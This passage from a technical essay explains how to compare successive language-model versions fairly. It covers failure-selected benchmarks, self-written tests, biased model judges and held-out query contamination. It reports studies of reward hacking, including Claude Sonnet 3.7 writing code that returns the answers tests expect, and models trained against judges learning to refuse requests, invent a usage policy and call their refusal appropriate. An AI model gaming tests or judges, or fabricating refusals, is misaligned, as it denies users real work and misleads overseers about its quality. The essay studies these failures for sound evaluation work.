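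The TruthfulQA benchmark gives a rough idea of the effect's size in one real comparison. Its questions invite common falsehoods, and its makers chose some of the questions because GPT-3 had answered them wrongly. Ouyang and colleagues found that on the remaining questions InstructGPT still improved significantly on GPT-3, but by a couple of percentage points less than on the full set.

### Old failures in system cards

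Tests built from earlier models' failures are now a regular part of system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessors on Production Benchmarks, made from difficult conversations in real use. OpenAI built them around cases in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5 describes these benchmarks in almost the same words.

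The warning about error rates is correct, but the comparison between versions needs a warning too. OpenAI includes the older models' scores to show relative performance, which selection by failure also distorts. It takes those scores from the latest versions of the older models, which should avoid the worst case, where recorded failures are counted as the old version's score.

When failures are rare, the distortion can be very large. For example, an old version that always responds safely to 98% of queries, and half the time to the other 2%, is safe 99% of the time overall. Every failure the developer collects comes from that 2%, so the old version scores 50% when retested on those queries. An equally safe new version with unrelated weak spots scores 99% on them. Real versions share many of their weak spots, so the real bias will be smaller, but nobody can work out how much smaller from these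 scores alone.

The same card is more explicit about jailbreaks, which are queries designed to get a model to help with something it should refuse. OpenAI instructed attacker models to write a fixed set of jailbreaks that would work on earlier GPT models. Those earlier models refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected because the attacks were designed against the earlier models.

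Half of these attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This is a sensible way to check whether Astra had only learned to resist the attackers it trained against. It doesn't remove the other bias, because OpenAI had all the attackers target its past models, so queries held out from training could still be chosen against the old version.

OpenAI also ran attackers that read the model's replies and change their approach over several turns. Each version then faces attacks fitted to its own weaknesses, which makes the comparison fairer. Astra again did better than its predecessors, so the improvement in robustness is probably real, although the fixed set doesn't measure its size well.

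Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) gives results for tests with and without this kind of selection. The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a habit of cheating on coding tasks, for example by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. Anthropic picked out by hand a set of tasks on which Sonnet 3.7 had shown some tendency to do this. It also wrote tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, because of a bug in a test or a missing component, and did not choose those by Sonnet 3.7's failures. These are the rates of cheating:

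| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-picked tasks, cheating found by a classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Hand-picked tasks, cheating found by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 80% | 19% | 7% |

Opus 4 cheated 80% less often than Sonnet 3.7 on the hand-picked tasks and 35% less often on the impossible ones, by the classifier's count. Selection may explain some of that difference, but the two sets also contain different kinds of task, and the hand-picked ones came from the kind of material used in training. The choice of measure matters a good deal too, since the reduction on the hand-picked tasks was only 43% when measured by the hidden tests. The new models cheated less in every row, so there is little doubt that they improved. The average reductions of 67% and 69%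 that Anthropic reports across its tests are harder to interpret, because they include the tasks it picked because of Sonnet 3.7's failures.

### Tests that a model writes for itself

In some self-improvement loops, the model proposes a change to itself, writes questions to test the change, and decides whether to keep it. These questions are likely to favour the newer version, because the model can write them about the things it has just changed.

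Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, set up loops of this kind with six models. Each model started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation, and could rewrite it. The model drafted new instructions, held test conversations with a copy of itself that followed them, and then either adopted the draft or stopped. In the runs relevant here, its task was to create a better version of itself.

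Stroganov then checked whether the adopted changes had improved the answers. For 58 changes by five of the models, he took questions that the model had written to test that change, which gave 76 comparisons. The model answered each question again, once under the old instructions and once under the new ones. The same model then judged the two answers without knowing which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and if its choice depended on the order, Stroganov counted the answers as indistinguishable. He ran all the judging first with the judge following the old instructions, then again with no instructions.

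These are the results with the judge following the old instructions:

| Changes | New version better | Old version better | Indistinguishable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First change, from no instructions | 9 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| Later changes | 9 | 11 | 40 | 60 |
| All | 18 | 16 | 42 | 76 |

With indistinguishable pairs counted as half a win each, the new version's win rate was about 62% for first changes and 48% for later ones. There were too few comparisons to show that later changes did harm, but the results give no sign of steady improvement. The judge without instructions favoured the same side for each model as the judge with the old instructions, and the two agreed on 51 of the 60 later comparisons. For first changes, the judge without instructions adds no information, because the old instructions were empty and so the two judges were identical.

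Claude Opus 4.5 made few changes to its instructions, and the new version won 7 of its 10 comparisons. GPT-4o kept rewriting its instructions for up to 101 rounds, and in all 20 of its comparisons the judge's choice depended on the order of the answers. GPT-5.1's changes lost 8 comparisons and won 3, and the judge repeatedly preferred the shorter, more focused answers GPT-5.1 had given under its old instructions.

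The models had nevertheless adopted every one of these changes after testing them on their own questions. Stroganov found that they relied on a single conversation per test, and that none of their 631 written justifications mentioned that a good answer might have been luck. Regression to the mean also applies here, because a draft adopted after one lucky answer will tend to do less well on the next attempt. Stroganov removed the advantage of the lucky answer by having new answers written.

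His audit shows that a model can choose the questions and still fail to produce a version that wins on them. It cannot show that the questions were neutral, because he did not run the same comparisons on anyone else's questions. Many of the questions were also routine requests, for which two reasonable sets of instructions may produce equally good answers. He changed only the instructions, not the model's weights, so the old and new versions were more alike than two versions from a training pipeline usually are.

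Comparisons between different models give clearer evidence that a model has an advantage on a test it wrote. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated all the texts into English, and a scoring program unrelated to any of them ranked the translations of each text from first to third. Each model ranked slightly better on its own texts than on the others' texts, by an average of 0.09 to 0.24 of a place.

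A model's texts resembled one another even when their topics differed, although the instructions had asked for variety. Some texts were badly repetitive, and the model that wrote them translated them better than its rivals did. Choosing a more varied set of texts reduced the bias, though not equally for every model. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues chose these languages because they make differences between the models easier to see, and they expect the bias to be much weaker in languages that the models write well. However, *Silencer* (2025), which measures the same kind of bias on other tasks, found that some models did worse on model-written benchmarks than their general ability would suggest.

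Neither study compares successive versions of one model. Any advantage should go to the version that writes the test. But whichever version writes it, the two should share most of the advantage if they write in much the same way.

The bias grew when the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations. For Claude Opus 4, it rose from 0.09 to 0.55 of a place. Each of the three models ranked itself first on average across the languages.

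## Does a held-out query help if the judge also helped train the model?

A held-out query helps only partly if the judge also helped train the model. It removes the advantage of having trained on that query, but a version that has learned the judge's preferences can still score higher on any query by matching them.

A preference model imitates human choices imperfectly. Suppose it gives long answers higher scores than people would. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely whatever the reason for the score, so the new version learns to write longer answers, even to queries it was not trained on. Keeping only the highest-scoring candidate answers for supervised fine-tuning, as Meta did, also encourages longer answers.

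Write E(M) for the judge's average error on the answers of model M, meaning the average score the judge gives minus the average score the answers deserve. On held-out queries drawn at random from the target distribution, the expected result is

measured gain = true gain + E(new) − E(old).

The errors cancel if the judge overrates both versions equally. Training against the judge tends to raise E(new), so they often don't.

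In the running example, suppose the judge is a model that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones that sound confident. The old version solves 60% of the held-out queries and gets wrong answers past the judge on another 5%, so it scores 65%. The new version solves 62% but has learned to sound confident and gets wrong answers past the judge on another 12%, so it scores 74%. The measured gain is 9 points when the true gain is 2, and a larger held-out set would not correct this error.

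### Two preference models from one dataset

Having people compare the versions is the most rigorous check, but it is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also tried a cheaper one that applies the idea of a held-out set to the judge. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained assistants by reinforcement learning against the first preference model and scored them with the second.

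The two preference models agreed closely for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that they diverged, with the first giving higher scores than the second. Each preference model had learned some chance patterns from its own half of the data, and the assistant could exploit only those from the first half. This is also a form of optimism, but the model has overfitted to the judge instead of the queries.

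Bai and colleagues ran the experiment with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger preference models were harder to exploit. The absolute level of a preference model's scores has no meaning, so before comparing scores from different preference models, they subtracted each one's average score on a fixed set of several thousand samples. Without this step, a harmless difference in level could be mistaken for overfitting.

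They warn that the experiment isn't conclusive, because both preference models learned from comparisons gathered in the same way and so may fail in the same ways. If the crowdworkers were too easily impressed by long answers, both models would probably have learned to reward length and kept agreeing. Divergence is therefore good evidence that a version is exploiting its judge, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it isn't.

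### From held-out queries to live conversations

Bai and colleagues also used human choices to evaluate their final assistant. They saved snapshots of it during reinforcement learning and asked crowdworkers to talk to two models at once. At each turn both models replied, the crowdworker chose one reply, and the conversation continued.

They had also scored each snapshot's replies to held-out queries with the preference model and converted the scores to Elo. A one-point difference in score corresponds to about 174 Elo points, or a predicted win rate of 73%. These predicted Elo scores were much higher than those from the crowdworkers' choices.

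To find out why, they calculated Elo in four ways, each differing from the one before in a single respect:

| Conversations | Judge | Basis of the Elo score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out queries | Preference model | Average scores |
| Crowdworkers' live tests | Preference model | Average scores |
| Crowdworkers' live tests | Preference model | Its choice in each pair of replies |
| Crowdworkers' live tests | Crowdworkers | Their choice in each pair of replies |

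Moving from held-out queries to live conversations (the first row to the second) explained a significant part of the gap. In a held-out query, the snapshot wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in a live conversation the two models being compared had written all the earlier replies. One possible reason for the smaller lead in live conversations is that both models continued from the replies the crowdworker had preferred, so the weaker model benefited from the stronger one's earlier replies.

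Switching from average scores to choices made little difference. Bai and colleagues had suspected it might matter, because score differences may not add up properly. For example, if one model leads a second by 2 points and the second leads a third by 2, the total gap of 4 points implies that the first beats the third 98% of the time, even if the real figure is lower.

The rest of the gap is between the last two rows, where the preference model and the crowdworkers judged the same replies differently. Someone who saw only the first and last rows would have attributed the whole gap to the preference model. A developer who changes the queries and the judge at the same time can't tell which change made the gain shrink.

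### Meta's reward models, GPT-4 and people

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used two judges to compare successive versions of Meta's chat model with ChatGPT on the same 1,586 safety and 584 helpfulness queries. According to Meta's reward models, which had also guided the training, the chat model overtook ChatGPT on both safety and helpfulness after the third round of reinforcement learning. When GPT-4 judged, the advantage was smaller, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

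Touvron and colleagues expected GPT-4 to be more neutral. But OpenAI made both GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so GPT-4 may have favoured ChatGPT, which could explain some of the drop. That bias would matter less for comparing the versions with one another, because they were all compared with ChatGPT.

The lead was even smaller with human judges. On about 4,000 other helpfulness queries, the largest Llama 2 chat model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, a win rate of about 52% if a tie counts as half a win. Those queries included no coding or reasoning, so the change of judge may not be the only reason for the smaller lead.

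On Meta's internal test sets, GPT-4, the more independent judge, predicted the annotators' choices less accurately than Meta's reward models did. It can still be the better choice for comparing versions, because the new version has had no chance to learn GPT-4's mistakes.

Meta also scored the models with another reward model, trained on a variety of public datasets, and saw no sign that its own reward models were drifting away from human preferences. It asked people to evaluate major versions. It also had the new and previous versions answer fresh queries side by side in the next round of annotation.

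A model can also overfit to the people who supplied its training data. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with held-out labellers, who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did.

In a second experiment, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. This drop of 2.8 points is small, so most of what the reward models had learned was common to the groups. However, the labellers were all people hired to label data, and Ouyang and colleagues say that more work is needed on broader groups of users and on queries where people disagree.

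### Retraining the judge in every round

Touvron and colleagues thought that updating the reward models in each round might have kept them in line with human preferences. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea in a simulation where a 7-billion-parameter reward model, instead of people, supplied the true preferences. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices and trained a 410-million-parameter language model against the small ones. They ran four rounds and scored the results on 2,000 unseen instructions.

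In the first round, the true score fell below zero as the language model moved far from its starting point. Over later rounds, the gap between the small reward model's score and the true score narrowed. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Improvements shrank after the third round for most methods, and with every method the reward model still overestimated the true score somewhat after the fourth. The models were small and the human was simulated, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a commercial assistant, but the experiment supports Meta's guess that retraining helps.

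The order of steps within a round creates a further bias. Wolf and colleagues first collected comparisons between the old version's answers, then trained a reward model on them, then trained the new version against that reward model. The reward model was therefore trained on corrected examples of the old version's faults, but not on any of the new version's. If a developer uses it to compare the two versions, it is likely to penalise the old version's faults and miss the new version's. The next round's reward model will have been trained on the new version's answers too, so it should be a fairer judge. A developer who keeps the answers can rescore both versions with it.

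Some recent training runs also score new queries with the reward model used in training. In the last training stage of *Rufus-Air*, the Amazon team used an open reward model called Skywork. Every five steps, the team recorded Skywork's scores for the model's answers to queries from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests. These scores can show whether the model is learning to score higher with Skywork on queries outside the training set, but not whether its answers are getting better.

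The team's final results are stronger evidence, because Claude Sonnet 4 judged them. Over that stage, the model's win rate against an early GPT-4 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard queries and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The model therefore did more than learn to get high scores from Skywork, unless Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge used for this benchmark, makes the same mistakes as Skywork.

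### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge that never supplied a reward can still favour one version. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by a stronger one, then use that stronger model, or a related one, to judge the result. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps the fine-tuned model.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 queries, and trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another on two public benchmarks. For each pair of students, they calculated the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under the two teachers. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and Mistral 7B as the student, the excess averaged 23.6%. At that level, a student with an average win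 rate of 50% would win about 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other.

They repeated this with judges that were less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training answers | Excess |
| --- | --- |
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
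| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Among question types, it was weakest on those with a definite answer, such as mathematics. It was also much smaller, at 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers for preference training instead of writing the answers themselves.

The students seem to have inherited their teachers' style. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, although the teachers couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the excess for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

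If a developer trains only the new version on GPT-4o's answers and then uses GPT-4o as the judge, the new version is likely to have an unfair advantage on every query, held-out or not. If the old version also learned from GPT-4o, much of the bias should cancel. But the bias grew with the share of training data that came from the judge, so a new version trained on a larger share would still have an advantage.

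Model judges also favour their own family without such training. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open model families compare answers from all four, with no model judging its own answers. On average, judges gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than the other judges gave it, with a range of 3.4 to 8.4 points. Controlling for human judgements of the answers did not reduce the effect.

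Differences in answer quality can easily disguise this kind of favouritism. The Qwen judge seems strongly biased, and the Yi judge hardly at all, if one looks only at how each treats its own family compared with the others. But the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, and by this measure the Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased, at 7.6 points each.

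Familiarity may partly explain why judges favour answers from their own model family. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token of an answer from its own family as to each token of one from another family. Accounting for this difference reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues don't treat that as proof that familiarity is the cause.

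Two versions of one model usually belong to the same family, so a judge should favour both to a similar extent. The judge is more likely to favour one version over the other when the developer switches to a new base model between versions, or when training makes the new version write more like the judge.

### Bringing in a separate judge

One remedy is to use one judge for training and another for comparing the versions. *QUBRIC* (2026) did this, training three models, each with a different reward judge, and scoring them all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three improved substantially on the starting model, by similar amounts, so the gain didn't depend on one particular reward judge.

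The team had used the older Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge for its main results, but that model was no longer available. The team therefore used the new judge to rescore every model in these later comparisons, including the starting model. Otherwise, a change of judge could have looked like a change in the models.

*Autorubric* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of judge can matter. On 81 validation queries, the model's average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 with the judge used in training. With GPT-5.4-mini, which played no part in training, it rose from 0.772 to 0.795, a little over half as much. The number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 with the training judge, but only from 25 to 26 with GPT-5.4-mini.

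However, the team generated new answers for GPT-5.4-mini to judge. The two judges therefore scored different answers, and luck may explain some of the difference. The team had also picked the trained version because it scored high on these same queries.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cleaner design, in which all the judges score the same answers against the same criteria. One judge supplies the reward. The others, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, form a panel, and an answer meets a criterion only if all three agree that it does. Because the panel is stricter than a single judge, its scores will likely differ from the reward judge's, so comparing gains is more useful than comparing score levels. If scores rise a lot under the reward judge but little or not at all under the panel, the new version has probably learned to exploit the reward judge.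 A mistake in the criteria would affect all four judges, so it would not produce a gap between the two gains.

When only a related judge is available, a developer can try to correct its bias. Li and colleagues tested several methods, using GPT-4 to judge pairs of answers that people had already judged. One answer in each pair came from a model related to GPT-4. They measured bias as how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model's answer than wrongly rejected it. Before correction, the bias was 17.8 points. Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate held-out set reduced it to 7.3, while changing GPT-4's instructions did not reduce it (18.3).

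### Errors that judges share

A panel of judges is less independent than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or neither. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 items was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

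The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the panel, and on two other datasets it did better.

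Choosing judges from different families helps, but not by much. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges to check product labels for online shops. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families.

These figures are for judges reading ordinary answers. The danger is greater when training has searched for answers that fool one judge, because the same answers may fool others. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They then trained language models against the small judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the models' answers to 1,000 held-out queries.

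Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. The models trained against them earned ever higher scores from those judges while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall, so a second judge was enough to expose the problem. Other small judges reasoned before scoring, and the models trained against these scored very well with gpt-oss-120b too, on both the training and the held-out queries.

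The answers were nevertheless useless. The models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. The instructions to gpt-oss-120b already included a rule meant to guard against answers written to win high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the answers of one such model, with only 8 billion parameters, to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on around 90% of creative writing queries.

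The judges in this experiment were not fully independent, because the small reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. A judge from another developer might have done better. But a person who read a handful of the answers would have noticed the problem at once, so a developer should read some answers even when several judges agree that the new version is better.

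For code and mathematics, a program can often check the answer by running the code or comparing the result with a known solution. Such a check doesn't reward style, but a model can still exploit gaps in it, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did on coding tests. To catch this, a developer needs other tests that the model can't see and that played no part in its training.

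## How is a set of queries held out and kept clean?

A developer picks the held-out queries before training begins and keeps them out of all later development. Deleting them from the training file is easy but not enough, because very similar queries often remain there, and a query can influence the pipeline in several ways without being trained on.

### Choosing what to split

The simplest method is to hold out individual queries at random, which works if the queries are unrelated, but often they are related. Suppose a developer writes 100 templates for word problems, and a program fills each one with ten different sets of names and numbers. The developer then holds out 200 of the resulting 1,000 queries at random. On average, about seven of the nine other variants of a held-out query stay in the training set, and the chance that all nine are also held out is less than one in a million.

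Suppose the old version trained on none of this data and solves 60% of the queries. The new version solves 72% of queries from templates it trained on and 62% of queries from other templates. With the random split, the measured gain is about 12 points. If the developer holds out 20 whole templates instead, the test still has 200 queries, but the measured gain is about 2 points.

The right figure depends on the target distribution. If users only send queries from those 100 templates, the true gain is 12 points. If they send other kinds of word problem, 2 points is much closer to the true gain. So the unit to split by is whatever will be new when people use the model.

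For an assistant that will serve new customers, the unit to split by is the user, because people repeat themselves. Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's data this way in 2022. They assigned queries to training, validation and test sets by user ID, so nobody's queries were in both the training set and the test set. They also took at most 200 queries from each user and removed queries that shared a long opening passage. This last rule catches a standing instruction that a customer sends repeatedly with new text at the end. It misses templates that vary near the beginning, but splitting by user keeps most of those within one set, unless two customers copied the same wording.

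If several questions concern one document, such as a contract, they should all go in either the training set or the held-out set, because training on any of them exposes the model to the document. Developers can also hold out a whole source, such as a benchmark or a website.

Splitting by date imitates real use, where a version receives queries written after its training data. But the split stops working once newer models are trained on data collected after the queries were published. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, includes results on 454 programming problems published between August 2024 and May 2025. Those dates would have kept the problems out of the training data of models trained in early 2024. For models released in October 2026, the developer has to search the training data for the problems.

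### Keeping every stage away from the set

Developers often enlarge a set of queries by having a model paraphrase them, translate them or write similar ones. They need to separate the training and held-out queries before doing this. Otherwise a query can end up in one set and its paraphrase in the other, as can happen with two variants of one template. For the same reason, held-out queries shouldn't serve as examples for a model that writes new training queries.

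When a duplicate appears in both the training and held-out sets, it is usually better to delete the training copy. Common requests have the most duplicates, so deleting the held-out copies would leave a test made up of unusual requests, which is no longer a fair sample of the target distribution.

The preference model's training data must also exclude the held-out queries. If the preference model trains on people's choices between answers to those queries, it learns which answers people prefer for them, and the new version can learn some of this through the reward.

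The held-out set must also not be used to choose between checkpoints, the snapshots saved during a training run. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of the models and datasets behind current language models, records that LiveCodeBench, the source of NVIDIA's programming problems, was used both for validation during reinforcement learning and as a final benchmark. NVIDIA's team points out that if a leaked benchmark guides the choice of checkpoint, the developer may ship a worse model as well as report an inflated score.

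People can also carry information from held-out queries into training through their choice of data. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial purchasing, removed exact copies of its own benchmark from the training material. But it had also used the model's errors on that benchmark to decide what data to add, so it calls the benchmark a development diagnostic and not a blind test.

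Developers restrict access to the held-out queries because someone who has read them may unintentionally write similar training examples. For the human evaluations in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta withheld the queries from the teams building the models. Test queries can also enter the training data through logs, because a pipeline that gathers queries from logged traffic will collect them too unless the developer marks them.

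Freezing the set means keeping the reference answers, the scoring program and the judge's instructions unchanged, along with the queries. If the developer later corrects a faulty reference answer, both versions need new scores.

### Searching for shared word sequences

Developers usually find overlap by looking for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that occur in both a test query and a training example. They disagree about how long the run should be and how much overlap is too much.

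In *Tülu 3*, an open recipe for fine-tuning Llama 3.1, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) give a complete rule for identifying contaminated training datasets. A token in a test query counts as matched if it belongs to an 8-gram that also occurs in a given training query. If more than half of the test query's tokens match the same training query, the two queries count as overlapping. A training dataset counts as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the queries in any benchmark. They compared only the queries because developers often have a model rewrite the answers.

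Several popular public datasets failed this test. Cleaning NuminaMath-TIR, a set of mathematics problems, meant removing the 11.3% of it that overlapped with MATH. The method also caught problems that differed from a test problem only in their numbers. After repeated cleaning, the model's average score dropped slightly.

The method takes little enough compute to use on very large datasets. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, scanned all their training data against 208 benchmarks and removed the 88,625 documents that matched the 18 it reports. Even in the worst-affected type of data, only 0.026% of documents matched a benchmark. Many test questions could still have leaked, since one copy of each would be enough. The other 190 benchmarks may not be clean, so they can't be used as held-out tests for a later version without further checks.

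A search for overlapping queries can raise false alarms on multiple-choice questions that share only a list of options, and on writing tasks that share stock phrases. For open-ended queries, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) therefore counts an inexact match only if the queries also share something specific, such as a quoted title or a named person. The team removed 27 of 12,999 training queries.

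The tools can also fail silently. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one such case. Because of a preprocessing fault, the first version of its tool failed to clean the data against one reading-comprehension benchmark, and it handled another incorrectly. A developer can guard against this by planting some held-out queries in a copy of the training data and checking that the tool finds them.

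If the developer discovers the overlap only after training, they can still compare the versions on the clean part of the test. Touvron and colleagues measured what percentage of each test item's tokens lay in sequences of more than 10 tokens shared with the training data. They treated items below 20% as clean and items above 80% as contaminated. A comparison of two versions requires items that are clean with respect to both training sets. The clean items may be harder or easier than the rest, so the measured gain on them may differ for reasons unrelated to contamination.

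### Paraphrases and translations

Word matching fails if somebody has reworded the test. To find out how much this matters, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model reword whole benchmarks and then fine-tuned models on the result. HumanEval, one of the three, asks for short Python functions. Scores on the original questions, in per cent, were as follows:

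| Benchmark and model | Before | After training on reworded test | After training on translated test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 | |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (the language C) |

A 13-billion-parameter model thus reached about the level of GPT-4, which scored 67.0% on HumanEval. This is close to the worst case, because the training data contained a reworded copy of every test question, and on MMLU the models made 16 passes through those copies. Accidental contamination would normally have a smaller effect.

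Yang and colleagues then tested ways of finding such copies. One alternative to word matching uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. Their own method uses embeddings to select the most similar training examples, then asks GPT-4 whether each one is a reworded copy. The table gives results for the US history questions in MMLU, on 100 genuine pairs and 100 random ones. The F1 score is 1 if a method flags every genuine pair and nothing else, and 0 if it finds none.

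| Method | Exact copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared 10-grams | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, first model | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Embeddings, then GPT-4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The zeros for 10-grams are expected, because the rewording procedure retried until the copy passed such a filter. The results for embeddings depend heavily on the threshold for calling two texts similar. In abstract algebra, where all the questions resemble one another, a threshold of 0.8 (on a scale where identical texts score 1) separates copies from other questions fairly well. In sociology the same threshold misses copies, but a threshold of 0.4 would wrongly flag many algebra questions. Lambert and colleagues also tried embeddings, but couldn't reliably tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same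 subject, so they went back to 8-grams.

Some recent teams use embeddings only to find candidate matches. For *Rufus-Air*, the Amazon team found 26 contaminated pairs by matching 8-grams, then confirmed 42 more by reading the candidates that embeddings had found. Most were problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The team removed 658 examples, including all the borderline cases, and still says it can't rule out leakage. NVIDIA's team checked its fine-tuning data against 30 benchmarks, using two similarity measures to find candidates and a language model to judge them.

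Both kinds of search require the training data. Without it, evaluators can still test how familiar a model is with a text, for example by giving it half of a test question and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. Yang and colleagues consider this weak evidence either way, because a model may complete a question it has never seen, and a model that trained on a paraphrase won't reproduce the original. NVIDIA's team searches the data and also uses a familiarity test called CoDeC.

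### Relatives of the test in real training data

Yang and colleagues contaminated their models on purpose. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead looked for reworded test questions in all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data. They used embeddings to find candidates and a Gemini model to judge them. They found at least one "semantic duplicate" for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from the competition site CodeForces. None of the published filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates on its own.

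This definition is broad, however. A training example counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, and in 63% of the CodeForces pairs the two problems share an algorithm but have different problem statements. Many teachers would consider such examples legitimate practice, and a developer who removed them all would lose much of what makes the training useful.

A fine-tuning experiment gives a better idea of the harm. Spiesberger and colleagues took 250 murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark and wrote four altered copies of each of 125. They fine-tuned one Olmo model on 10,000 ordinary examples and another on the same examples with 500 of them replaced by the copies. After ten passes, the second model scored 16.9 points higher than the first on the 125 copied mysteries and 11.4 points higher on the other 125. In the same comparison with two Qwen models, the leads on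 the uncopied mysteries were 9.9 and 11.4 points.

Holding out half of a benchmark therefore gives little protection if the training data contains problems similar to those in the other half. The effect is less certain than the averages suggest. After five passes, the two Olmo models did equally well on the uncopied mysteries, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained on ordinary data got worse. In a separate experiment, training on altered MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

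The search also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained plain copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team reports results. The model scored 28.4% on ZebraLogic before reinforcement learning and 32.9% after. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused this gain. A good test would be to compare the gain on copied puzzles with the gain on uncopied puzzles of the same size. The sizes should match because the copies were mostly of the larger puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

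*Olmo 3* describes careful cleaning of the data for the last part of pretraining, including a search for every split of every benchmark in its test suite. But one unfiltered dataset at a later stage still spoiled a comparison between versions.

Developers disclose little about these searches. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and every method the developers named was a form of text matching. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes exact matches, matching passages and runs of 20 tokens. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic method but doesn't describe it.

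### Development and unseen suites

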